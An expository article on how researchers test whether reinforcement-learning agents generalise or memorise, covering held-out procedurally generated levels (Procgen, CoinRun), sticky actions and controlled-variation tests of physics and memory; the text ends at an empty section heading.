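# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents understand or memorise: held-out and dynamically generated levels

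## How a trained agent can score well by memorising

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Agents trained this way have reached very high scores in games, but a high score may mean that the agent has learned how the game works or that it has stored what to do in each situation that came up in training. Benchmark designers try to tell the two apart by testing agents on levels they have never played, but they disagree about which levels to use.

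In this debate, an agent "understands" a task if it acts correctly on new cases by using the structure they share with old ones. This definition concerns only behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

### Three mazes and two policies

A simple example is a maze on a five-by-five grid, with walls on some squares and a key on one. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. At each step it receives an observation, which in this example is a picture of the whole grid, and moves one square up, down, left or right. Reaching the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. If the agent hasn't reached the key after 20 steps, the episode ends with no reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in most modern agents it is a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the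 goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

A level is one layout of the walls and key. Designers can draw levels by hand or generate them with an algorithm, which is called procedural generation. The algorithm usually starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. Designers can therefore create held-out levels, which are used only for testing, by excluding some seeds from training.

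A model-free agent learns which actions to take, or estimates how much reward each will bring, directly from the rewards it receives. In the maze, it might learn to value "up" highly whenever the picture looks a certain way, without predicting where "up" leads. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, such as that moving into a wall leaves it where it was, and it can use those predictions to pick a route. The learning agents in the early experiments on memorisation were model-free.

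Suppose training uses three mazes. The key is in the top left corner of the first, the bottom right of the second and the top right of the third. In the third maze, walls block every path to the key except one along the middle row. One policy finds the key in the picture and takes the shortest open path to it. Another uses the picture only to identify the maze, perhaps from a single wall square, and then follows a stored route: four moves up in the first maze, four right in the second, and two up, four right and two up in the third. Both policies reach the key every time, so both score 1.0.

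The training score depends only on what a policy does in the training levels, and both policies earn the same reward there, so running those three mazes another thousand times will not separate them. In a fourth maze, with the key on the second square of the top row, which none of the stored routes crosses, the first policy finds the key, while the second follows one of its three routes and misses it. The network can learn these routes without anyone programming them in, because training can settle on any weights that produce good moves on the images it has shown, including weights that act as a table of routes.

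### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The usual notation for this comes from *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015), which described a decision process where a hidden, unchanging parameter, the context, sets both how the environment responds and what it rewards. Its example was a customer on a website, whose behaviour depends on things like age, location and device. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to levels, with the context, written *c*, serving as the seed. The environment draws *c* at the start of an episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The context fixes the starting state, the effects of actions, the rewards and what the agent observes, while the list of possible actions stays the same throughout. In the maze example, *c* would be the number of the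 maze, which the agent can't see, though it does see the picture.

The designer then picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. On Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, the standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range of seeds. The agent gets no practice on the test levels, which is why the literature calls this zero-shot testing. Write R(π, C) for the average total reward that policy π collects on levels whose contexts belong to the set C. The generalisation gap is then:

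Gap(π) = R(π, C-train) − R(π, C-test)

If the stored routes happen to pass over the key in two of ten held-out mazes, the route-playing policy scores 0.2 on the test, and its gap is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The key-seeking policy scores 1.0 on both sets and has a gap of 0. But a policy that wanders at random and finds the key three times in ten, in both training and held-out mazes, also has a gap of 0, although it has learned nothing. Kirk and colleagues warn about this case. They also warn that easier test levels shrink the gap and harder ones widen it, for reasons unrelated to learning. They advise reading the test score first and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between two algorithms with similar test scores.

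### Atari and the Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment, for years the most popular benchmark, gives agents a common interface to dozens of Atari 2600 games, but it offered no gap to measure between training and test performance. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tuned its learning methods on five games and then evaluated them on 50 others. On every game, however, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 scored episodes of the same game. This split could expose a learning method that suited only the five tuning games (one called DISCO did reasonably well on those and far worse on the rest), but not a policy that had memorised the game it was trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) still described training and testing on the same environments as customary.

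Atari made memorising unusually easy, because the emulator is deterministic. Each game starts in the same state, and the same joystick moves always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) exploited this with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every history it has been through, replays the best sequence found so far, and occasionally tries a random move in search of a better one. In *Asterix* the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the best-known model-free agent of the time. In *Space Invaders* it averaged 1,432 against 673. Replay doesn't work in every game, and in *Freeway* the Brute averaged only 1.1 against 32.2. But someone reading a leaderboard could not have distinguished its good scores from those of a skilled agent.

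Researchers had already tried to discourage this by varying the start of the game. The agent would sit through a random number of idle moves before play began, or take over from a point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues objected that everything after the start remained deterministic, so that methods like the Brute still did well. They proposed sticky actions instead. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one:

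executed action = new action with probability 0.75, previous action with probability 0.25

A fixed sequence of actions soon stops matching what is happening in the game. In *Asterix*, the Brute's score dropped from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123. In *Space Invaders*, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687.

Sticky actions expose the Brute, but the Brute is a very brittle memoriser. The route-playing policy in the maze would be sturdier if it stored a good move for every square of each training maze instead of just one path. If it were knocked off course, it could then carry on from wherever it landed. Doing well with sticky actions shows that an agent reacts to where it is, but not that it would react well in a level it has never seen.

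Researchers still test agents on their training games when they aren't trying to measure generalisation. *AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes a comparison with reinforcement-learning agents that each specialise in one game. Each agent played its training game in 30-second runs, without sticky actions, and the specialists ranked first on 14 of 16 games. This is a fair measure of how much specialist training helps on a single game, but it doesn't show how the same agents would perform if the game's layout changed.

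### What 10 to 10,000 training mazes taught

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) gave the clearest early demonstration that ordinary neural-network agents memorise. The researchers built their own mazes so that they could control the levels fully. Each maze held two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent lost a point if it had not taken the key within 200 steps, and lost 0.01 each time it tried to walk into a wall or obstacle. A perfect episode therefore earned 2.1. The mazes were of three kinds: an empty room of 9 by 9 squares, a 13-by-13 room with eight single-square obstacles, and a 13-by-13 layout of tunnels.

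A seed determined each level. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels with A3C, a standard model-free algorithm in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. They added another copy that played only held-out levels and never contributed to learning, to track training and test scores side by side. They ran 20 training jobs for each setting. The scores here are for the empty room and for convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. They are averaged over the three best agents in each setting, and the gap is the difference between the training and test scores.

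| Training levels | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Judged by training scores alone, these four groups of agents look equally good. On new mazes, the first group did about as badly as an untrained agent, which also tends to score below zero because it runs out of time. Harder mazes required more training levels to close the gap between training and test scores, and the tunnels required more than 1,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports overfitting outside grids too, in simulated continuous control, and good generalisation once the training data were diverse enough.

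The type of network also affected held-out scores. Densely connected networks, which have no built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it is on the grid, also scored 2.1 in training with every training-set size. On held-out levels they scored −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9, lower than the convolutional networks each time.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent can memorise by randomising the rewards in its training mazes. In each maze they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, and the seed fixed the outcome, so a diamond might be worth +1 in one maze and −1 in the next but never changed within a maze. An agent could therefore score well only by remembering which objects gave positive rewards in each maze. With 1,000 such levels, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 in training and −0.1 on held-out levels. With 10,000, the training score fell to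 1.2, which suggests that the networks were reaching the limit of what they could memorise. Larger convolutional networks raised that score to 1.6. On ordinary mazes with consistent rewards, however, the larger networks did as well on held-out levels as the smaller ones once they had 1,000 training levels, so extra capacity does not necessarily lead to memorising.

The study then tested random starts and sticky actions, both as training aids and as ways to detect memorisation. Training with random starts, where the agent begins at a random square of the maze, improved held-out scores a little, and sticky actions gave much the same result. Neither stopped agents from learning the random-reward levels almost perfectly. The two methods were worse at detecting memorisation. The researchers took agents trained without added randomness and scored them again on their training mazes with sticky actions,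 random starts or both. In the empty-room mazes, agents that failed on held-out levels kept high scores under all these conditions.

Single episodes suggest why sticky actions can fail to expose memorisation. One agent had trained on just ten tunnel mazes. In an unseen maze, it picked up one nearby object and then stayed in its corner until time ran out. In a training maze with sticky actions, it still collected everything worth having, correcting itself each time the game pushed it off its path. Sticky actions displace an agent by a square or so, and this agent had probably already passed through those squares during its slightly random play in training. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. A random start in the same training maze did expose the memorisation. The agent got stuck in another corner and lost 1.34 points by walking into walls, at 0.01 points per collision.

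Another agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, passed even that check. It had memorised the rewards, because they followed no pattern it could learn, but it had also learned to navigate mazes, so it could reach the objects from anywhere. The researchers picked these individual episodes as representative, so the episodes illustrate the averages but cannot replace them. The second agent is hard to classify as either memorising or understanding, because it did both, for different parts of the task.

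The evidence is mixed on whether added randomness prevents memorising. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game, and this raised test scores more than any other remedy they tried one at a time. They expected the benefit to vary considerably between environments. Noise on the training levels seems much less useful for detecting memorising than for preventing it, and Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test levels even for environments that are already noisy.

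### Which unseen levels?

That advice has become standard, but following it may test only one kind of generalisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends different distributions for training, validation and final testing. For agents that manage computer networks, it recommends holding out scenarios such as link failures and traffic shifts as well as seeds. For games, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats a new map, a new mode of a familiar game and a new game as tests of different kinds of generalisation, so an agent can pass one and fail the next.

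The same choice comes up in the five-by-five maze. A designer could draw a fourth maze from the same generator, or change one thing in a familiar maze, such as the colour of the key. The designer could also check this agent's training record and build a maze that combines a wall pattern and a key position it never saw together. Or the designer could change the rules, so that the key has to stay where it is and the agent must find out what earns reward instead. The route-playing policy might pass some of these tests by luck, and a policy with a sound grasp of the original maze might fail the last one only because the rules had changed. The designer therefore needs unseen levels that a memorising agent would fail and an understanding agent would pass.

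## The case for new random levels from the same generator

The simplest way to get unseen levels is to run the generator again. In a random-split test, the designer trains an agent on some of a generator's levels and tests it on others. The main argument for this test is that a good generator can make far more levels than any network could store, so an agent that does well on fresh ones cannot be replaying routes from training. The test is also fair, because the new levels follow the same rules as the old ones and have the same mix of easy and hard layouts. If an agent fails, a change in the game cannot be the reason.

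### From seed to playable level

A level generator makes a series of choices, each using a random-looking number computed from the seed. For the five-by-five maze, the first number could pick the key's square and the next five could pick the wall squares. The generator would then check that an open path leads to the key, and pick new wall squares if none does. The resulting layout only describes where everything goes. The game software loads it, puts the agent in its corner, draws the picture and applies the rules for movement and reward.

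Real generators follow the same pattern with more steps. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, built generators for four arcade-style games. One was *Zelda*, in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding enemies. Its generator lays out a maze with a standard algorithm, removes some walls at random and puts the player on a random empty square. It then places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player. The generator for the platform game CoinRun first picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. That setting influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

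The designer splits the seeds before training starts. In the usual Procgen test, the training program picks one of seeds 0 to 199 at random for each episode. The test program draws from the remaining seeds or from the full range, of which the 200 training seeds are too small a fraction to matter.

### How often a test level repeats a training level

Different seeds do not guarantee different levels. If a generator can make only a few layouts, two seeds will sometimes produce the same one, and an agent could then earn part of its test score with a stored route. If every layout is equally likely, the chance of this for one random test level is:

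P(repeat) = distinct layouts seen in training ÷ layouts the generator can make

If an agent has stored perfect routes for 100 of the 1,000 mazes a generator can make, each random test level has a 10% chance of being a repeat. A test of 200 levels would contain about 20 repeats, so an agent that knew only its stored routes would score about 10%. An agent that could also solve half of all new mazes would score about 55% (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5), rather than 50%.

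A little more variety makes repeats rare. In the five-by-five maze, the key can go on any of 24 squares, and five walls can fall on the other 23 in 33,649 ways, which makes 24 × 33,649 = 807,576 layouts. Several hundred thousand remain after the generator discards those where walls cut off the key. If 500,000 remain, the chance that a test level repeats one of the 100 training levels is 100 ÷ 500,000, or 0.02%. About 96% of 200-level tests would then contain no repeats, and the agent with only stored routes would solve almost nothing except by luck.

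CoinRun has 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion. If an agent trains on 16,000 of them, the chance that a random test level repeats one is about 1 in 270,000. Justesen and colleagues estimated that their generators could make around 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. Repeats are more likely among easy levels because they have fewer objects to arrange.

Some environments have too few layouts. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) tested agents on CoinRun and on a MiniGrid task in which the agent passes through gaps in walls to reach a goal. Separate seeds were enough for CoinRun, but the MiniGrid task had so few possible layouts that the researchers added small random changes to the observations to make sure the agents had not met them in training. Because the layouts themselves did not change, a memorised route would still reach the goal if the network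 tolerated the noise. A generator with more layouts would be a more convincing remedy.

### CoinRun: from 100 levels to two million

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun for this kind of test. The agent starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the agent on contact. The coin is the only reward, and an episode ends when the agent takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on itself, with two small squares painted in a corner to show its speed, which a still image would not reveal. The designers deliberately kept the game simple. With enough levels and training time, their agents learned to play almost perfectly, so a low test score reflects the training set more than the difficulty of the game.

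The researchers trained agents on eight fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on one unbounded set that used a new random seed for every episode. Each agent trained on the unbounded set encountered about two million levels. All the agents trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular model-free algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They also compared two convolutional networks: Nature-CNN, a three-layer network first used for Atari, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The scores below are percentages of levels solved.

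| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN's test score nearly matched its training score, while Nature-CNN's was still 12 points lower. With even more levels, Nature-CNN's gap narrowed partly because its training score fell, which is another reason to read the test score first.

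Two other games needed even more levels. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of maze around it and has to remember where it has been. With 1,000 training mazes, agents solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, they solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to collect several scattered coins, the average training and test scores met at about 12.2 points with 25,600 levels, and both rose to about 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute such rises to an implicit curriculum, meaning that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that help with the hard ones.

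The researchers then held the training set at 500 levels and tried standard remedies from image recognition. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network, narrowed the gap between training and test scores. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed it less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised test scores, as did data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours. Combining L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and augmentation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone. The researchers suspected that the three address similar causes of the gap.

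These results support testing agents on new levels as well as using the remedies. Reinforcement-learning researchers had seldom used regularisation, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because it has no visible benefit when training and test levels are the same.

### Procgen: the same test in 16 games

CoinRun was only one game, so its results might not have held in others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built Procgen, a suite of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. In *Heist*, for example, the agent collects coloured keys in a maze to open the matching locks and reach a gem. In *BigFish* it eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in *Miner* it digs for diamonds under falling boulders.

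The designers gave each generator as much freedom as the game allowed, so layouts, artwork and the position and timing of objects all vary. They believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. The games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core and share the same 15 actions and picture size, so one training program works for the whole suite. Most of the challenge lies in recognising objects and reacting to them. The standard versions require little memory and no special methods for finding rare rewards, although some games have variants that do. This makes generalisation easier to study on its own, but a high Procgen score is weak evidence of memory or long-term planning.

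Each game has two difficulty modes. In hard mode, the recommended test involves training an agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours of GPU time per game. Easy mode, meant for researchers with less computing power, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps and took about three hours.

The designers trained PPO agents in hard mode on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, training scores also rose once the set passed a certain size, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they begin to generalise. The designers chose 500 levels for the standard test because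 that number is near this threshold. The gap that researchers report on Procgen is therefore partly a result of the test's design, which deliberately gives agents too few levels so that better methods can show an advantage.

A second experiment comes closest to comparing this approach directly with the older way of testing. In easy mode, agents always played the same levels in the same order. Completing one level led to the next, and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in an Atari game. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent at the first several. The designers then put the levels in random order. Scores fell sharply, and the designers concluded that the agents had "learned almost nothing" about the wider range of levels.

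They also compared network sizes, using IMPALA-CNN with one, two and four times its usual number of channels. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the channel multiplier. Larger networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on unseen ones, while the small Nature-CNN hardly learned at all.

To combine the games into one figure, the designers put each score on a common scale:

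normalised score = (R − R-min) ÷ (R-max − R-min)

R is the agent's average reward, R-max is roughly the best possible score, and R-min is the score of a policy trained with its view blanked out. In CoinRun, R-min is 5 and R-max is 10, so an agent that sees nothing still gets the coin in about half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. Testing on new random levels therefore stops an agent from scoring well by memorising routes, but it can still earn reward through a single habit that happens to suit many levels. Normalising the score subtracts the reward from that habit, so an average reward of 6 in CoinRun becomes a normalised score of only 0.2.

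### Difficulty that follows the agent

A generator can also match levels to the agent's ability. Justesen and colleagues gave their generator a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 and made a new level for every training episode. Difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

This worked well in *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*. After 40 million steps, agents trained this way won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty. Agents trained only at the highest difficulty won none, probably because they almost never reached the goal and so had no reward to learn from. In *Zelda* the advantage was small: 4.51 points against 4.38 after 100 million steps, out of a possible 6.87. In *Boulderdash* the method made results worse. Agents stopped winning when difficulty reached about 0.2, so they never practised on hard levels. They scored 4.9 on those levels, against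 8.3 for agents trained only at full difficulty.

Justesen and colleagues also trained agents without a generator. One *Zelda* agent trained on a single hand-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but did worse on average than random play on four other hand-made levels. Training on generated levels prevented this kind of memorising, though the researchers warned that an agent can still overfit to the kind of level its generator makes, which becomes apparent when it plays levels from another source.

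### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen's random-split test, usually the version that needs less compute. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) described training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps as the most frequently used setting in the literature. Later work has kept the 200 levels even for quite different kinds of agent. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, used them for a model-based agent that trains inside a learned model of the game, and tested it on levels from 201 upwards.

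Some recent improvements come from network design. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer to IMPALA-CNN that averages each feature map (a grid recording where in the picture a visual feature appears) into a single number, which makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position. Its largest version, with 35% fewer weights than IMPALA-CNN, scored 17% higher on unseen levels. In easy mode, the two designs scored similarly on the training levels but differed on new ones, so a test without held-out levels would have largely missed the improvement.

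Jesson and Jiang started from VSOP, a model-free algorithm that explores more than PPO. They let the agent see the last 16 frames instead of one, changed the network so it could detect patterns over time, and doubled its width. A smaller version of the same changes did not help PPO and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a better network to use.

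Two other studies changed how the agent represents game situations or estimates value. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built HYPER++, which represents game situations in a curved geometry with more room for branching possibilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, made a more stable form of Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN. The table gives mean normalised scores on test levels. The scores for HYPER++ and its baseline are averages of the published results for each game, after conversion to Procgen's scale.

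| Study | Baseline | Baseline's test score | New method's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesson and Jiang | VSOP | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Klein and colleagues | PPO | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | PPO | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different baselines and evaluation programs. Within each study, the new method clearly did better on levels it had not seen, but none of the results is close to 1.0.

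An agent can score higher on test levels by learning more in training or by carrying more of what it learned over to new levels, and the results for HYPER++ show some of both. On the same scale, the PPO baseline averaged 0.45 on training levels and 0.29 on test levels, while HYPER++ averaged 0.52 and 0.39. HYPER++ raised the training score and reduced the gap between training and test scores by about a fifth.

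Results differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. In *Dodgeball*, the raw test score rose from 1.8 to 9.4, and in *BigFish* from 3.6 to 20.0. *Jumper* hardly changed. The baseline scored 8.2 in training and 5.1 on new levels, and HYPER++ scored 8.5 and 5.3. In *Heist*, HYPER++ did worse than the baseline on new levels (2.3 against 3.7), and the gap shrank by almost half only because its training score fell even further, from 6.8 to 4.0. Chen and colleagues list *Heist*, *Maze* and *Chaser* among the games that remained hard for their method, pointing to rare rewards and the need to plan far ahead.

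### What an average score leaves out

*Heist* also illustrates the main complaint about this kind of test, that researchers cannot tell from one average what the agent failed to learn. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 easy *Heist* levels for 25 million steps and compared them with an agent that pressed buttons at random. On the training levels, the trained agents averaged 6.94 points and random play 3.54. On held-out levels, the trained agents averaged 3.00 and random play 3.15, so what they had learned was of no measurable use in a new maze. But a *Heist* level awards 10 points for the gem and nothing for progress towards it, so researchers cannot tell from the score whether the agents missed the keys, took them to the wrong locks or got lost on the way.

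The score can also depend on how the test program chooses actions. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and the program can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tried both on *Miner* agents after a short training run of 8 million steps. On held-out levels, the agents scored 5.93 points with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, compared with 1.17 for random play. The choice of rule therefore determined whether the same networks beat random play. Keshari also checked 12 published Procgen codebases, 11 of which tested on held-out levels. All 11 sampled actions from the policy (at least for agents of this type), but nine did so without an explicit choice in the test code.

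High scores are ambiguous too. CoinRun's coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that looks for the coin can earn the same score as one that just heads right past the obstacles. Other researchers later tested this possibility by moving the coin.

Supporters of random-split tests have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. The test is meant to show whether an agent depends on the particular levels it trained on, and it does so with little effort and without anyone having to guess which features the agent might misuse. Cobbe and colleagues argue that mastering a Procgen game requires a policy that copes with everything the generator varies. They also published separate curves for each game and offered the normalised mean for cases where a single number is necessary. Keshari recommends reporting random play on both sets of levels and stating how the program picks actions, and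 notes that measuring random play takes only minutes.

This answer is convincing only for features that the generator varies. CoinRun's generator puts the coin in the same position in every level, so testing on new seeds can't show whether the agent relies on that position. A designer who wants to find out has to move the coin deliberately.

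## The case for changing one known feature at a time

Moving the coin in CoinRun would be a controlled-variation test, which changes one chosen feature of a familiar environment and keeps the rest the same. Supporters of these tests want to find out what an agent failed to learn, as well as whether it failed. Suppose an agent always reaches a coin at the right-hand end of a level but runs past it when the designer puts it in the middle. The coin's position must explain the failure, because nothing else changed. A low score on new random levels can't be traced to a single change in this way.

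### Inside and outside the trained range

Such a test requires an environment with adjustable features, which Kirk and colleagues call a controllable environment. Some features are numbers, such as the strength of gravity or the number of enemies. Others are choices from an unordered list, such as a colour scheme. With a numerical feature, the designer can test new values inside the range used in training (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation).

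Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. In a simplified version of their example, each cell of a small grid pairs a friction value with a gravity value, and a designer trains a simulated walking robot on three of the cells. Both values are 1.0 in the first, only friction is lowered to 0.5 in the second, and only gravity is lowered to 0.5 in the third. The remaining cells are possible tests.

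| | Gravity 0.5 | Gravity 0.75 | Gravity 1.0 | Gravity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.5 | New combination | New combination | Training | Extrapolation |
| Friction 0.75 | New combination | New combination | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Friction 1.0 | Training | Interpolation | Training | Extrapolation |
| Friction 1.25 | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |

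In the cells marked "new combination", both values lie inside their trained ranges, but the robot never practised with both below 1.0. The survey's term for this is combinatorial interpolation. It is harder than ordinary interpolation because the robot had no chance to learn that friction and gravity can vary together.

The grid lets the designer tell apart two robots with the same average score. Suppose one robot succeeds in 90% of attempts when friction is 1.25 and gravity is 1.0, in 90% when both are 0.5, and in 30% when friction is 1.0 and gravity is 1.25. Another succeeds in 70% of attempts in all three cells. Both average 70%, but the first has a problem with strong gravity, so its designer knows what to work on.

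A failure inside the range of training values also counts more against the agent than a failure outside it. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to act correctly on values entirely outside its training range. They expect extrapolation to require something extra, such as built-in assumptions about how the environment varies. If a robot is trained at gravity 0.5 and 1.0, a failure at 0.75 is therefore more worrying than a failure at 1.25.

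### Why seeds alone make a poor diagnostic

A designer can't draw such a grid for an environment that offers only a seed. Seeds have no meaningful order, so level 201 is no more like level 200 than like level 9,000. In Procgen, as Cobbe and colleagues describe, one seed fixes the layout, artwork and object positions together. Kirk and colleagues argue that the only meaningful choice researchers can make about the test in such an environment is how many seeds to train on. To measure performance on one feature, researchers would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. They would also struggle to confirm that a test level contained a combination of features the agent had never met.

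The survey argues against relying on seeds alone. It still argues that testing on held-out seeds should become standard throughout reinforcement learning, because it at least catches memorising. It also accepts that designers need generators to produce enough variety. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 used seed-based generation, and many of those also had features that researchers could control.

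Kirk and colleagues recommend this mixture for future environments. One of their examples is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game that generates its floor layouts from a seed but lets researchers set the visual features. Another is MiniHack, where researchers specify as much of a level as they want and the generator fills in the rest.

### Early tests of physics and memory

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared algorithms on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had two or three adjustable physical properties and came in three versions. The default version used fixed values, the random version drew values from a range around them, and the extreme version drew values from just outside that range. In the Pendulum task, for instance, length and mass were each 1 in the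 default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version.

The researchers trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. They measured how often the agent achieved a goal, such as walking 20 metres, because a heavier robot uses more energy and can earn less reward for the same walk. They then reported three figures:

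- Default is the success rate after training and testing on the default version.
- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- Extrapolation combines the three cases where the test went beyond the training values: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme.

The extrapolation figure is the geometric mean of the three success rates (the cube root of their product), so one very poor result lowers it sharply. For example, success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% give 32%, while their ordinary average is 43%.

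Two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C), were standard model-free methods. The others added a technique for coping with change. EPOpt concentrates training on the 10 per cent of episodes with the lowest rewards, to make the agent robust. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts across episodes, so it can work out the current physics as it acts. The RL² agents used networks with memory, and the others used simple feed-forward networks. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent.

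| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on average but helped in only three of the six tasks. The other specialised agents often failed to learn even the default version, so their low scores are better evidence that they were hard to train within 15,000 episodes than that their approach to generalisation was wrong.

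The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the cart and pole, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation. On the hopping robot, PPO scored 86% by default, 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation. The researchers could tell that the hopping robot had trouble outside its trained range, but not whether motor power, body density or joint friction was responsible, because the extreme version changed all three at once. In a grid of two properties, the extreme version covers only the four corners, so testing one property at a time would need the cells along the edges between them, where only one property is extreme.

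In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) built similar tests for 13 memory tasks. They trained agents on small and large versions of each task, then tested them on a medium version (interpolation) and an extra-large one (extrapolation). In one task, the agent sees coloured blocks in a room, passes through a corridor to a second room and has to find the block that differs there. Gates in the corridor held the agent for 0 or 10 seconds in training, and for 5 or 15 seconds in the tests. The tests also used new colours, such as yellow and pink in place of red and blue.

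Agents generalised well on some tasks, such as recognising whether an image had appeared before. No agent generalised fully on the harder tasks, and performance dropped more on the extra-large versions than on the medium ones. The best agent overall combined a short-term memory, a searchable store of past observations and extra training in predicting what it would see next.

The tests changed both the size of the task and its images or colours, so either change could explain a drop in performance from training to testing. Comparing the medium and extra-large versions isolates the effect of size, because both used the new images or colours.

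### HackAtari: making familiar games easier

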